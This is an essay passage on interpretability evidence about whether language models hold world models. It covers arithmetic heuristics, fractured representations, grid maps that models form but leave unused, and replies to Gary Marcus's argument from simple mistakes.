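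When a model computes 226 − 68, one neuron might promote answers between 150 and 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers between 140 and 165. Each pattern fits several wrong answers, but only 158 fits all three. The researchers found that switching off the neurons for one pattern mainly reduced accuracy on problems in which that pattern occurs. They describe the model's method as a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised list of answers.

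A system that relies on many heuristics would be reliable where many of them overlap, but could fail on an ordinary-looking problem where few apply or one is misleading. Marcus would expect this pattern of mistakes, and a model that followed the method taught in school wouldn't produce it.

But heuristics can combine into a general computation. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model determines which of two numbers is greater. Some neurons make local comparisons that work only when the numbers fall within certain ranges. Later neurons combine these into a general comparison that almost perfectly captures whether the first number is greater. They write the result along a single direction in the residual stream, and this direction affects the model's answer.

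As with Othello-GPT's local rules, it matters whether the heuristics produce a shared result that later computations use or each influence the output separately. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe seem closer to the second case, because they promote answers directly. But the shared adder for numbers, months and hours in *Arithmetic in the Wild* is evidence that some of the computation is general.

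*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website that bred new networks from the pictures people repeatedly chose as interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained others in the usual way to reproduce the finished picture. Changing one weight in a bred network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth was open. Similar changes in the trained networks usually distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

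They call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. A fractured representation stores one fact in several disconnected pieces, such as by representing the left and right halves of a symmetrical face separately. An entangled representation mixes things that should be independent. Both kinds of network draw an almost identical skull, so one can't tell them apart from the output alone.

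Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their experiments don't test this. Language models may be less prone to it, because a model has to use what it knows about France in millions of different sentences, which should favour shared representations, while a network that draws a single picture never has to use its knowledge of faces for anything else. The swaps that changed France's capital, language and continent together suggest that language models do sometimes share representations. But the swaps for animals and numbers failed, so other knowledge may still be fractured.

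### Maps that form but go unused

Researchers can sometimes verify that a model has the right representation even when it gives the wrong answer. In a second study in 2026, Lepori and colleagues gave models the hidden-grid task from the first section, without solved examples from other grids. Both open models and closed commercial ones failed, although models can form a representation of such a grid from a random walk over it.

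Matsutani and colleagues found that adding such examples makes models use their map more. The examples improved performance in nine models from seven families. They helped even when their grids differed in shape from the one in the question, so the models can't simply have copied the layout.

The examples also moved the map to a different part of the activation. A probe that could read the map in prompts with solved examples failed in prompts without any. When the prompt contained examples, the models attended more to the walk relative to the instruction in the middle and later layers. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the map moves to where later computations can read it. The evidence is only correlational, because they didn't move the map themselves in a prompt without examples and check whether the answers improved.

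The models improved partly by using the map better and partly by learning shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the possible answers. Solved examples also helped with Othello, tasks on websites and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, but the puzzle results are hard to interpret. The models solved so few puzzles that the researchers counted correct squares instead. By that measure, copying the input unchanged scores 51% on the first version of the test and 57% on the second.

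These results are still the clearest counterexample to the assumption that a model that answers wrongly lacks the relevant knowledge. A probe shows that the models had learned about the grid, although someone who saw only their wrong answers would conclude that they hadn't. The car-wash results are similar, since telling the model to state the task first also helped without adding knowledge. But nobody has looked inside a model that recommends walking to see whether it represents the car as still at home.

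### From an error to a missing model

A system can have a model of a domain and still make simple mistakes about it, though Marcus's argument assumes otherwise. Karvonen's chess network represents almost every square correctly but still makes about one illegal move in every 500. The random-walk taxi network has an accurate map but makes illegal turns, partly because its representations of different intersections interfere with each other. People with good models of the world make simple mistakes too, and some told Opper that they would walk to the car wash.

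Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* argues that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well. As an illustration, it reports a five-year-old's answers to Marcus's test questions. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single error as proof that a model lacks a world model. It is weaker against the pattern Marcus describes, in which a model makes simple mistakes about a subject it can also explain in textbook terms, because a five-year-old who gets a question wrong usually can't give that explanation.

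Tokenisation, interference and failure to use knowledge explain some errors better than a missing world model does. But if such explanations were accepted for every wrong answer, no error could count as evidence against a world model. Each explanation can be tested. A mistake caused by tokenisation should disappear when the model receives the letters separately. If a competing concept causes the mistake, suppressing that concept should help, as it did for many of the decimals. Knowledge that the model has but doesn't use should reappear when someone asks a plain question without distractions. An error that persists through all these tests is good evidence that the model lacks the relevant representation, or at least a link within it. The reversal curse is an example, since asking the question more plainly doesn't help GPT-4 name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

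A model's error can be evidence of incoherence even when the model contains the relevant knowledge. Llama-3.1 ranked the same two decimals differently depending on the layout of the prompt. GPT-4o broke a rhyme scheme it had just explained. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the car had to be at the car wash but did not recommend driving there. Finding the relevant knowledge inside these models would explain the contradictions, but their outputs would still be inconsistent.

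Miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is much weaker evidence, because it concerns the spelling of tokens and little else depends on it. The paired questions are the most informative of the recent tests because they measure how far a model's decisions follow a change in the situation, and they catch models that give the right answer only out of habit. On that evidence, the best models of mid-2026 are about as consistent as people in everyday decisions that involve an unstated requirement. Some other models rarely miss the requirement but still apply it in many cases where it no longer holds.
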